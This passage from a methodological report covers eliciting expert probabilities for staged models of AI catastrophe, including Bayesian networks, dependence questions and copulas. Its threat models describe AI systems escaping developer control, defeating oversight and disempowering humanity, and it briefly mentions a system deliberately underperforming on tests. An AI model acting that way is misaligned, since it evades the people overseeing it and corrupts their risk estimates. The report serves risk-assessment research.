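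Splitting a stage more finely also requires the expert to give higher probabilities for each step, which is the worry behind the multiple-stage fallacy. If an expert puts a stage at 40% and the analyst divides it into two steps, the expert must give each about 63% to stay consistent. Answering 50% for both lowers the stage to 25%. Asking about the undivided stage as well would show that the answers differ, but not which is better.

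### Stages of catastrophe or layers of survival

Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe, and one of his reviewers, a forecaster, complained that this steers people towards low estimates. The reviewer compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players look for positions that will probably let them win. In his view, people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower it. Carlsmith's stages instead prompt readers to ask how likely one system, or one set of systems, is to take over, and readers may forget how many different groups could build such systems.

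Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in much that his report leaves out, including people misusing well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. He accepted that the report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. The reviewer's answers to the six stages were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, about six times Carlsmith's figure. So the structure does not force a low estimate on someone who has thought about the number of developers, though it might still force one on a panel member who is new to the question.

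Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four layers of safety:

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make them so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
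- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable systems that do aim to destroy it.

Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. Cappelen and colleagues therefore apply the chain rule to the four failures. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 65.6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Someone who puts every layer between 5% and 25% gets a range of 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which would be right for five layers.)

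The aim is to shift some of the burden of proof to people who think the risk is negligible. Suppose you give the two plateaus together an 80% chance. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, you must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work in the remaining 20% of futures, which is a strong view given that both problems are unsolved.

Each survival story, though, enters the calculation as the probability that it fails. A catastrophe requires all four layers to fail, just as it requires all six of Carlsmith's stages to happen, so middling answers still lower the estimated risk as the analyst adds layers. They raise it only when the chain ends in safety. If reaching a safe state takes three steps and an expert gives each 50%, the chance of safety is 12.5% and the chance of not reaching it is 87.5%. An analyst who suspects that a panel's answers drift towards 50%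 could ask for a chain of each kind and compare the results.

The choice of framing also determines the direction of error from omissions. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, observes that a missing survival story makes the estimate too high, while a missing route to catastrophe makes it too low. He recommends using both methods, with survival stories giving an upper bound and routes to catastrophe a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong. His example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Dung argues that adding a layer for "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

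In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their figure is an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's case as a fifth story, but they doubt they overestimated the risk by much. They compare the task to guessing whether a friend will miss a party, where a short list of reasons covers nearly every case. This comparison makes their list seem more complete than it should, because we have no experience of civilisations surviving the arrival of extremely powerful AI to match our experience of people missing parties.

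The bounds also allow only for omissions. If experts give too little weight to the earlier failures, both products may be too low, and the supposed upper bound can lie below the true probability. An analyst also can't directly compare Carlsmith's 5% with the 6.25%, because they describe different events. Carlsmith's figure is for disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, whereas the survival stories cover a few thousand years and include near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, whether caused by rogue AI or human misuse.

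### When the failure of one layer weakens the next

Early in their paper, Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges facing the four layers "structurally independent". Later they acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to control. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, tries to work out how such an overlap changes the total probability.

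People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, and considers the two equally likely ways for oversight to succeed. The first group is unavailable once alignment has failed, so he halves the chance that oversight works, from 50% to 25%. This raises the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%. He describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. He then rules out another kind of oversight, banning powerful AI, because it is unavailable once the cultural plateau has failed. That leaves oversight with a third of its original 50% chance of working, and the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

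The direction of the change is plausible, but Grossi's assumptions conflict. He assumes that aligned AI always provides working oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance, then so does oversight by aligned AI, which can account for half of all successful oversight only if oversight is certain to succeed. His figures illustrate how dependence could matter, but they shouldn't be used as a correction factor.

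The 50% that Cappelen and colleagues use for oversight is already conditional on the failure of alignment. An expert who meant it that way has no reason to lower it, and an analyst who lowers it anyway corrects for the same dependence twice. Grossi's argument is more useful before the experts answer, as a reminder in the question that any oversight method that relies on trustworthy AI has failed if alignment has failed.

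Grossi also imagines a ban that fails. After an alarming accident, funding for AI research dries up, but a powerful system still emerges, mostly by improving itself, and the people who have to control it have only outdated methods. Oversight is then less likely to work than if nobody had tried a ban. A yes/no layer hides this difference because it records a failed ban and no attempt at a ban as the same outcome. An analyst who takes the scenario seriously needs three outcomes for that layer: the ban holds, it is tried and fails, or it is never tried.

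Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which success at one layer undermines another. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Early oversight therefore affects the chance of a later ban, even though the ban comes first in the chain. The chain rule gives the same result in any order, but an expert will struggle to estimate the probability of a ban without knowing whether an accident has already happened. It is usually easier to put the stages in the order they would occur, and to split any layer that acts at two different times into two stages.

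### Drawing the shared causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. To include a shared cause, the analyst draws it as an extra event with an arrow to every stage it affects. This makes the assumed dependence visible, so a critic can dispute a particular arrow. Adding a shared cause also changes how many questions the experts have to answer, and the counts for six yes/no stages are given below.

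| Design | Questions | What the answers provide |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, each stage given all the earlier ones | 6 | The overall estimate |
| One shared cause with two values, which carries all the dependence | 13 | The overall estimate, the probability of each stage in each world, and every joint probability |
| Full joint distribution | 63 | Every joint probability, with no assumption about dependence |

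Six yes/no stages can turn out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The probabilities of these outcomes must add up to 100%, so the analyst has to estimate 63 of them. With a shared cause, the analyst asks 1 + 2 × 6 = 13 questions, one about the cause and six about the stages for each of the cause's two possible states.

Sixty-three questions would be a lot, but not unheard-of. SaferAI's cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), needed 50 estimates from each expert in each round. A bigger obstacle is that many of the 63 questions would make little sense, such as how likely APS systems are to disempower humanity in a future where nobody can build them.

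Even if six questions are enough for the overall estimate, asking seven more has two advantages. First, experts no longer have to infer the state of the world from the earlier stages. In the two-worlds example, the expert gives 90% for the hard world and 30% for the easy one at every stage. Second, the estimate is easier to revise. If new research lowered the probability of the hard world from 50% to 20%, the analyst could lower the total from 29.6% to 12.0% without another round of questions.

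For AI, the difficulty of alignment is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. It affects whether developers can build safe systems, whether deployed systems seek power and, if Cappelen and colleagues are right about the overlap, whether anyone can control them. Strong competition between companies or states could increase the incentive to build APS systems, shorten testing before deployment and make a joint response to an accident less likely. The speed of progress could also affect several stages, because it determines how long people have to notice and fix a problem.

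Murray and colleagues suggest a less obvious cause, the quality of the tests. If testers fail to bring out what an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on test results will be too low. They expect that the probability of this happening would matter more than any other parameter in a model that included it.

An analyst has to define a shared cause precisely enough that two experts could later agree on whether it was present. Experts could interpret "alignment is hard" in different ways. A claim such as "the leading developer could not have made its first APS system safe with two more years of work" is still difficult to verify, but the experts would at least be judging the same situation.

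Each extra cause increases the number of questions. Two yes/no causes that both affect all six stages create four worlds, which require 24 questions about the stages and three about the causes. If the causes are independent and each stage depends on only one of them, 14 questions are enough. Leaving out these arrows cuts the number of questions by about half, but omitting an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another.

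If a network omits a shared cause, the stages are still correlated within each world it models, and multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer. Suppose a network includes the difficulty of alignment but not competition. In the world where alignment is hard, two stages each have a 90% chance if competition is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, and strong and weak competition are equally likely. An expert asked about each stage in that world says 60%, and the network multiplies these to get 36%. But the chance of both stages is 81% under strong competition and 9% under weak, which averages to 45%. If strong competition instead made one stage likely and the other unlikely, and weak competition did the reverse, the right answer would be 27%, so 36% would be too high.

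The analyst can guard against this by asking, within each world, for the probability of each stage given the earlier ones. The chain rule then makes the product for each world exact, even if the diagram leaves out some causes, and there are still only 13 questions. Experts again have to condition on earlier stages, but they should have less updating to do because the most important cause is already fixed. The 13 answers also no longer determine every joint probability, which matters only if the analyst wants more than the overall estimate.

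### Choosing the panel and running it

Experts decide whether to join a panel, and their reasons may be related to their views. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established track record or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. If people who think AI will transform cyberattacks are more willing to spend weeks on the subject, those nine may have given higher figures than the other 34 would have. A study of AI catastrophe faces the same risk. One easy precaution is to ask in the invitation for a quick estimate of the whole path, so that the analyst has some answers from people who then decline.

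When the same experts estimate every stage, the analyst can multiply each expert's own answers before combining them across the panel. That isn't possible if engineers judge only whether alignment fails and political scientists judge only how governments respond, because nobody supplies a complete chain. SaferAI kept the same people for the whole model, partly because having estimated some parameters helps in estimating the others.

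Many panels follow a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. SaferAI used a modified form called IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. As Murray and colleagues describe it, each expert first studies the model and background material alone, then gives estimates with written reasons. The organisers collect these, show the group the median answers and lead a discussion focused on the largest disagreements. The experts then make a second estimate individually, and they don't have to agree or change their minds. The organisers combine only the second set of answers.

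For each quantity, the protocol asks for four numbers in a fixed order:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. a best guess;
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two.

This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts who must consider the extremes before giving a best guess may be less inclined to set a narrow range around it, and they can choose the range's confidence level. The organisers also provided forecasting guidance and simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters questioned the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

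Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of accuracy, because a persuasive member can lead everyone to the same mistake. Keeping the first-round answers at least lets the analyst see how far the discussion moved people. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as they might if they knew that equally informed colleagues disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This suggests that the width of a range meant different things to different people, though it doesn't measure calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

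Some answers needed a follow-up question because they could have been either considered opinions or misreadings, and averaging them into the result doesn't show which. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently ignoring that figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

### SaferAI's model of cyber risk

In SaferAI's method, risk is the product of how often people attempt something harmful, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success does. The work has six steps:

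1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the stages of an attack and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. The cyber study used two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems.
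5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could do benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that produces a distribution for the yearly damage.

For step 3, the team drew up estimates from past incidents and statistics and had a specialist review them. People who review finished numbers may go along with them, so Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The team had raised one of them from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person, who knew that some values might be false.

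The network joins stages with three kinds of gate. An AND gate requires every step to succeed, an OR gate requires at least one of several methods to work, and a CHOICE gate applies when the attacker can try only one of the methods. If two methods have a 40% and a 30% chance of working and are independent, an OR gate gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%. If the attacker is equally likely to choose either, a CHOICE gate gives 35%. If the attack needs both, an AND gate gives 12%. Someone modelling AI catastrophe has to make the same distinction, for example by using an OR gate for several groups that could each deploy a dangerous system and an AND gate for several safeguards that must all fail.

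An OR gate can also have a "leak", a small probability that success comes by a route not shown in the model. SaferAI set this to zero for simplicity. There is more reason to include it in a model of AI catastrophe, because critics often fault staged estimates for omitting routes.

When two routes share a stage, the method estimates that stage once. Suppose both routes begin with the same event, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, each route independently has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each route then has a 20% chance overall, and treating the two as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is 50% × (1 − 0.6²) = 32%, because both routes fail whenever the shared event doesn't happen.

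The method represents other shared causes as common parents, which are nodes with arrows to all the stages they affect. In the cyber models, benchmark scores are common parents, since an AI system that can do harder tasks may help at many stages of an attack. Each scenario also holds some causes roughly constant by covering one level of attacker and one type of target. Murray and colleagues mention copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into one with a chosen dependence, for cases in which stages seem correlated but nobody can name the reason. They left copulas out to keep the method simple.

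Each run of the simulation draws every parameter from the answers of one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's high values are used together. But the simulation draws each of that expert's parameters separately, so it ignores any common source of the expert's own uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues asked experts to judge each stage given only the benchmark score and the success of the previous stage, not of all the earlier ones. They consider this equivalent for the overall probability of success because an attack needs every stage, but that reason isn't sufficient. The shortcut is exact if a stage can succeed only when all the earlier ones have, because success at the previous stage then implies success at the rest. Otherwise it discards evidence. In the two-worlds example, an expert who considers only the previous stage gives 60% for the first stage and 75% for each of the other four,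 which multiply to 19.0% instead of 29.6%. The benchmark score may account for some of the remaining dependence, but it doesn't measure how well a particular target is defended. A questionnaire about AI catastrophe should list all the earlier stages in each question.

The methodology paper acknowledges other limits in how it treats dependence. The model doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more attackers would probably try a method that works well. The model also treats alternative routes as independent unless they share a stage. Because the cyber models treat each stage as either succeeding or failing, they cannot represent a partial success that makes a later stage harder.

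In seven of the cyber study's nine scenarios, the model estimated higher expected damage with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could do every task in the benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied between scenarios, and no single factor dominated.

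The nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. A language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. For ransomware, which both estimated, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

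Murray and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because AI was already increasing the risk there. They believe the method would also suit loss of control over AI, but have not tested it there in depth. Loss of control has no equivalent of the "without AI" estimates in step 3, and the cyber models look one year ahead, not decades. The workload would be manageable, since six stages and one shared cause take 13 questions. At four numbers each, that is 52 numbers per round, compared with about 200 for each expert in the cyber study.

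## Asking experts how stages depend on each other

To find out how two stages depend on each other, an analyst can ask experts for a probability, a correlation or a word such as "strong". People answer some of these questions much better than others. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed the formats in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* and found 53 case studies where analysts had asked experts about dependence. The most common model was a Bayesian network, used in 61% of cases, and analysts mostly filled these networks in with conditional probabilities or verbal ratings. But in experiments, people find conditional probabilities hard to judge and often give sets of answers that can't all be true.

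A model of AI catastrophe could include the following two stages. Stage A happens if, by 2040, a leading AI company deploys a system against the advice of its safety team. Stage B happens if, by 2040, an AI system runs outside its developer's control for at least a month. Either could happen without the other, and fierce competition between companies would make both more likely.

### Yes/no stages

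The table gives a sample question in each of four formats. The right-hand column shows how an expert might answer if she gives each stage a 40% chance and thinks the link between them is fairly strong.

| Format | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | "Suppose you learn in 2040 that a leading company did deploy a system against its safety team's advice. How likely is it that an AI system has also run outside its developer's control for a month?" | 70% |
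| Joint probability | "How likely is it that both of these things happen by 2040?" | 28% |
| Correlation | "What is the correlation between the two events, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation?" | 0.5 |
| Verbal rating | "How are the two events related, from 1 (very strong negative) through 4 (no relation) to 7 (very strong positive)?" | 5 or 6 |

A conditional probability suits yes/no stages best, because the chain rule uses it directly. Asking the expert to "suppose you learn" that A happened encourages them to treat A as evidence about the world, including how hard companies are competing, and not only as a possible cause of B.

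A joint probability can also be used directly in the calculation, but people overestimate conjunctions, as the experiments with marbles and world events showed. Some people also take "and" to mean "and then" and answer with the conditional probability. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, recommend clearing up such misunderstandings in training. Many of the remaining mistakes can be caught with arithmetic. For example, an expert who answers 70% to the joint question above has made a mistake, because it can't be more likely that both stages happen than that A happens.

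Correlations work badly for yes/no stages because the stages' marginal probabilities limit how high the correlation can be. If A has a 90% chance and B a 10% chance, the correlation can't exceed 0.11, even if B never happens without A. An expert who answers "0.8" for this pair has given an impossible number, although her view of how the stages are related may be sensible.

Verbal ratings are easy to give but hard to interpret. One common conversion subtracts 4 from the rating and divides by 3, so a 5 becomes a correlation of 0.33 and a 7 ("very strong positive") becomes 1, though few people who choose that label mean a perfect correlation. Nuclear safety engineers have their own verbal levels of dependence, with a formula for each. In a study of AI, ratings are probably most useful at the start, for choosing which pairs of stages to ask about numerically.

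### Reading the answers back

The analyst should ask for the marginal probabilities first. Otherwise, as Werner and colleagues point out, each expert conditions on their own unstated marginal probabilities, and the analyst can't compare or combine the answers.

The expert in the table has said 40% for A, 40% for B and 70% for B given A. The joint probability is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, compared with 16% if the stages were independent. These three answers also determine everything else about the pair. Out of 100 futures:

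| | B happens | B doesn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| A doesn't happen | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

B happens in 12 of the 60 futures without A, so

P(B given not A) = (P(B) − P(A and B)) / (1 − P(A)) = (0.40 − 0.28) / 0.60 = 20%.

The correlation between the events is the gap between the joint probability and its value under independence, divided by a term that sets the scale:

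(0.28 − 0.16) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5.

The expert never gave the 20% figure herself, so it is a good one to read back to her. The analyst might say, "Your answers imply that if no leading company overrules its safety team, there is still a 20% chance that a system runs out of control for a month. Does that sound right?"

Suppose she replies that P(B given not A) should be 35%, because a system could also escape during internal testing. Her figures now conflict, because she gave B a marginal probability of 40%, but 40% × 70% + 60% × 35% is 49%. She could raise the marginal to 49%, which leaves the joint probability at 28%, or keep it at 40% and lower P(B given A) to 47.5%, which reduces the joint probability to 19%. The analyst shouldn't make this choice for her, because it changes the overall estimate by about a third.

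Sometimes the implied figure is impossible. If she had given A a 60% chance and kept her other two answers, the joint probability of A and B would be 42%, more than the 40% she gave B, and P(B given not A) would be −5%. She may have judged B without considering how likely A was.

In many chains a later stage can't happen without an earlier one, so the implied probability of the later stage when the earlier one doesn't happen should be close to zero. If it is well above zero, either the marginal probability of the later stage is too high or the expert has in mind a route that the model leaves out. The analyst should ask the expert which explanation is right.

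### Dates and other quantities

A model may also contain quantities, such as the year in which something becomes possible. Let X be the year companies can first build APS systems, and Y the year developers can first reliably check what objectives a system has. Which comes first could matter a great deal. Suppose an expert's median for X is 2040, meaning she thinks X is equally likely to be earlier or later, and her median for Y is 2045.

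To elicit a conditional exceedance probability, the analyst asks a question with the medians as thresholds: "Suppose APS systems arrive later than 2040. How likely is it that reliable checks arrive later than 2045?" An answer of 50% means the dates are independent, and a higher answer means they tend to be late together. The analyst can use other thresholds, such as the latest 5% of dates, if the extremes matter most.

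Analysts use the term "concordance probability" for two different questions. In SHELF, a protocol in which a group of experts discusses the evidence and agrees on one distribution, it means the probability that both quantities fall on the same side of their medians. An analyst would ask, "How likely is it that both dates are later than your medians, or both earlier?" The answer must equal the exceedance probability in the previous paragraph. When both thresholds are medians, "both later" and "both earlier" are equally likely, so the concordance probability is twice P(both later). P(Y later given X later) is also twice P(both later), because X has a 50% chance of being later than its median. An expert who answers 70% to one question and 55% to the other has misunderstood something.

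The other version compares two random cases: "Pick two AI companies at random. One releases new models more often. How likely is it that this company also has more serious safety incidents?" An answer of 50% means no relation. (The sample question in Werner and colleagues' review compares two different measurements of the same case, which doesn't match the formula printed with it. *Expert Judgement for Dependence Elicitation* (Werner, Hanea and Morales Napoles, 2015) words it correctly.) This format needs a population to draw from, so it could help with parts of a risk model that concern companies, AI models or incidents, but not with the arrival of APS systems, which happens once. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, observes that a scatter diagram of two such one-time quantities would only ever contain one point, whose position the expert is uncertain about. The format also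 suits yes/no stages poorly, because two random cases will often tie.

For quantities, analysts usually ask experts for a rank correlation, which compares the ranks of values rather than the values themselves. It can range from −1 to 1 whatever the marginal distributions are, unlike the correlation between two yes/no stages.

The analyst can also ask in the units the expert normally uses, such as "If you knew that APS systems would arrive in 2050, when would you expect reliable checks?" People tend to adjust too far when answering such questions, which psychologists call insufficiently regressive prediction. Told that one date is ten years later than expected, they move the other by nearly ten years as well. If the expert is equally uncertain about both dates and the relation is linear, moving the date for reliable checks by the full ten years implies a correlation of 1. With a correlation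 of 0.5, she should move it by five years, from 2045 to 2050. Telling her what correlation her answer implies may be enough to correct it.

### Joining the answers with a Gaussian copula

Experts' answers about pairs of stages don't fully determine the joint distribution. A Gaussian copula fills in the rest by assuming a particular pattern of dependence, based on the bell curve. Clemen and Reilly (1999) use one to build models from marginal distributions and correlations, which takes fewer questions than asking experts for every conditional probability.

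For dates, the analyst first replaces each year with a score at the same percentile of a standard bell curve, so the median year becomes 0. The scores then follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*. If the expert gives probability *p* to the exceedance question at the medians,

*r* = sin(π(*p* − ½)).

An answer of 70% gives *r* = 0.59. A simulation draws pairs of scores with this correlation and converts each score back into a year. If the expert's uncertainty about each date is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of ten years, APS systems arrive before reliable checks in 64% of futures when the dates are independent and 71% when *r* is 0.59.

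A yes/no stage happens if its hidden score passes a threshold, which is 0.25 for a stage with a 40% chance. For A and B to happen together 28% of the time, their hidden scores need a correlation of 0.71, not the 0.5 calculated earlier for the events themselves. Putting 0.5 into the copula is an easy mistake to make in a spreadsheet, and it lowers the joint probability from 28% to 24%.

If a stage C also has a 40% chance and is linked to A and to B as strongly as they are to each other, the pairwise answers allow any probability from 16% to 28% for all three stages happening. The Gaussian copula gives 22%, which assumes an 80% chance of C once A and B have both happened. The analyst could have asked the expert for that number instead. For a short chain of yes/no stages, asking one more conditional question is better than using a copula. Copulas are more useful when a model has several dates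 or other quantities, or when nobody can name the cause of a correlation.

The copula's shape can also affect how often extreme values occur together, even when the rank correlation is the same. A Gaussian copula makes joint extremes comparatively rare. Werner and colleagues cite its wide use in financial modelling before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice. An analyst studying catastrophe should have a reason beyond convenience for choosing a Gaussian copula.

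### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose the expert considers a third date, Z, the year in which governments agree on binding limits. She says there is an 80% chance that X and Y fall on the same side of their medians, an 80% chance for Y and Z, and a 50% chance for X and Z. Each answer is plausible alone, but the three are inconsistent. If X and Z fall on opposite sides, Y must be on the opposite side from one of them. Her first two answers give each of those cases a 20% chance, so X and Z can fall on opposite sides at most 40% of the time, and her third answer would have to be at least 60%.

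In a Gaussian copula, the 80% answers correspond to correlations of 0.81, which means the correlation between X and Z must be at least 0.31. The expert's 50% answer for X and Z corresponds to a correlation of 0, so no joint distribution fits all the answers. O'Hagan says the person running the session has to help the experts reconcile their answers. He considers methods that fit a standard family of distributions to be unreliable for more than four or five dependent quantities.

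Conditional rank correlations on a network avoid such contradictions. The analyst puts the quantities in an order and asks about X and Y, then about Y and Z, and then about X and Z given that Y is known. The last correlation can take any value from −1 to 1 without contradicting the others. If the other two correlations are both 0.81, a conditional correlation of 0 gives X and Z an ordinary correlation of 0.65, while −1 gives 0.31 and 1 gives 1.

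Few people can judge a conditional correlation directly, so analysts ask for an exceedance probability with two conditions and convert the answer to a correlation. They might ask, "Suppose X and Y both turn out later than your medians. How likely is Z to be later than your median for it?" This brings back some of the difficulty, because earlier answers restrict the new one. If the expert said 70% when told only that Y is late, and thinks X and Y are independent, the new answer must be between 40% and 100%, because the 70% is an average over futures in which X is late and those in which it is early. The analyst has to work out this range and explain it during the session, which makes the question less natural.

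*Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner, Bedford and Quigley, 2018) describes a method that avoids long lists of conditions by dealing with two quantities at a time. The expert starts with a broad question, such as how likely one quantity is to exceed its median if the other exceeds its own, and then answers narrower questions about the extremes. Each question has only one condition, and before each answer the analyst calculates the lowest and highest values consistent with the earlier answers. The expert can stop at any point, and the method fills in the rest with the distribution closest to independence.

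Their example concerns terrorist attacks in Central Asia and Western Europe in 2017. Sixteen experts supplied the marginal distributions, and one expert then answered six questions about dependence. In the manuscript, this expert puts the chance of more than 197 attacks in Western Europe at 2.5% if Central Asia has more than 199, but the chance of more than 225 at 4%. This is impossible, because any year with more than 225 attacks also has more than 197. The table also gives Western Europe a 3% chance of exceeding its median in an extreme year for Central Asia. Independence would make this 50%, yet the paper describes the relationship as slightly negative and close to independence. Perhaps some of the figures are joint probabilities printed as conditional ones. The method is designed to prevent inconsistent answers, but someone still needs to check the final table.

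In a staged estimate, showing the expert a permitted range can hide an error in her marginal probabilities. If A has a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, P(B given A) can't exceed 67%. An expert who wanted to say 80% should probably reconsider the 40% rather than just settle for 67%. The method's default of filling gaps with the distribution closest to independence is also questionable when the main worry is that experts treat the stages as too independent.

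A simpler approach, which O'Hagan calls elaboration, is to choose quantities that don't depend on each other. In a study of long-term illness among older people in the UK in 2035, the experts judged only the change in the rate of illness. The analysts multiplied that change by the current rate and the projected population, treating all three as independent. For the two AI dates, an analyst could ask when APS systems will arrive and how many years earlier or later reliable checks will come, provided the expert thinks the gap doesn't depend on the arrival date. Asking about each stage separately, first assuming alignment is hard and then assuming it is easy, follows the same idea.

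### How well people answer each format

The best-known comparison favours asking directly for a correlation. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six question formats in two experiments and found that this one was more accurate than the others and not prone to inconsistent answers. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some basic statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, or a stock and a market index. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. Concordance questions and verbal ratings did fairly well. The students found the conditional and joint questions the hardest.

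These results are a weak guide to AI catastrophe. Everybody has seen thousands of people of different heights and weights, and business students have seen plenty of share prices, so the participants could draw on something close to data. Weather forecasters also judge correlations well, but they get frequent feedback. Other researchers, including Gokhale and Press in 1982, concluded that even trained statisticians have trouble estimating a correlation from a scatter diagram.

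Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2013) used a more realistic network to ask 14 experts about sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air in Alabama. They asked one group for direct correlations and the other for conditional exceedance probabilities. Direct correlations did better on one measure of error, and the three most accurate experts had all used them, but exceedance probabilities did better on another measure. The groups had worked with different versions of the model, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

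Two other experiments in the review suggest ways to improve conditional questions. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found that people made much better conditional judgments when given a joint probability table, which supports using a table of 100 futures like the one above. Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2004) let participants experiment with a simulation in which three causes could make a rock defy gravity. Participants were most accurate when asked how likely the effect was with one cause present and all others absent, including causes outside the model, and least accurate when they estimated the conditional probabilities directly.

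That last question could suit a stage with several separate possible causes. An analyst might ask how likely a system is to escape control if its developer skipped testing but nothing else went wrong, then ask the same about theft by outsiders, and combine the answers. But the formula for combining them assumes that each cause works independently, which is false if, say, theft is much more dangerous when the developer has skipped testing.

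Revie and colleagues (2010) compared five techniques for asking experts how quantities depend on each other, using life expectancy, student height and weight, and vehicle breakdowns. The most accurate technique was to tell the expert the value of one quantity and ask for a new estimate of the other, as in the question about checks if APS systems arrive in 2050. It also produced no inconsistent answers.

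O'Hagan writes that there is essentially no research on which judgments about two quantities experts make most reliably. That is true for the kind of quantity that matters here, which nobody has ever observed, though it understates what these experiments contribute. An analyst with yes/no stages should probably still ask for conditional probabilities, despite their poor results, because the alternatives are harder to interpret for such stages and telling experts what their answers imply catches many of the inconsistencies. Training should also help, since experts in large nuclear safety studies became familiar with conditional questions, and feedback improved accuracy in the experiments of Clemen and colleagues.

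Asking each expert about the same correlation in several formats is useful mainly for finding mistakes. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging correlation estimates over more formats improved accuracy, but adding experts generally helped much more. So an analyst with a fixed budget should recruit another expert before adding another format.

### Confusing a conditional probability with its inverse

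People often answer a question about P(B given A) with P(A given B). In a 1982 study, Eddy reported that doctors confused the probability that a patient with cancer has a positive X-ray with the probability that a patient with a positive X-ray has cancer. Werner and colleagues list several explanations. One event may resemble the other, so the two probabilities feel the same. People may neglect how common each event is. They may also start from the group that comes to mind more easily, such as "people with cancer" rather than "people with a positive X-ray".

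Reversing a conditional probability can cause a very large error in a chain of stages, because later stages usually require the earlier ones. In Carlsmith's model, if power-seeking AI has disempowered humanity (stage 5), it has almost certainly done a trillion dollars of damage (stage 4), so P(stage 4 given stage 5) is close to 100%. His estimate of P(stage 5 given stage 4) is 40%.

A standard remedy is to ask about frequencies: "Imagine 100 futures in which a leading company overrules its safety team. In how many of them does a system run out of control for a month?" This tells the expert which group to start from. It also helps to read back the P(B given not A) that her answers imply. Suppose an expert gives A a 40% chance and B a 30% chance, and believes that 70% of the futures with B also have A. Then P(B given A) should be 52.5% and P(B given not A) should be 15%. If she instead gives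 70% for P(B given A), the implied P(B given not A) is only 3%, which she is likely to notice is too low.

### Reading causation into "given"

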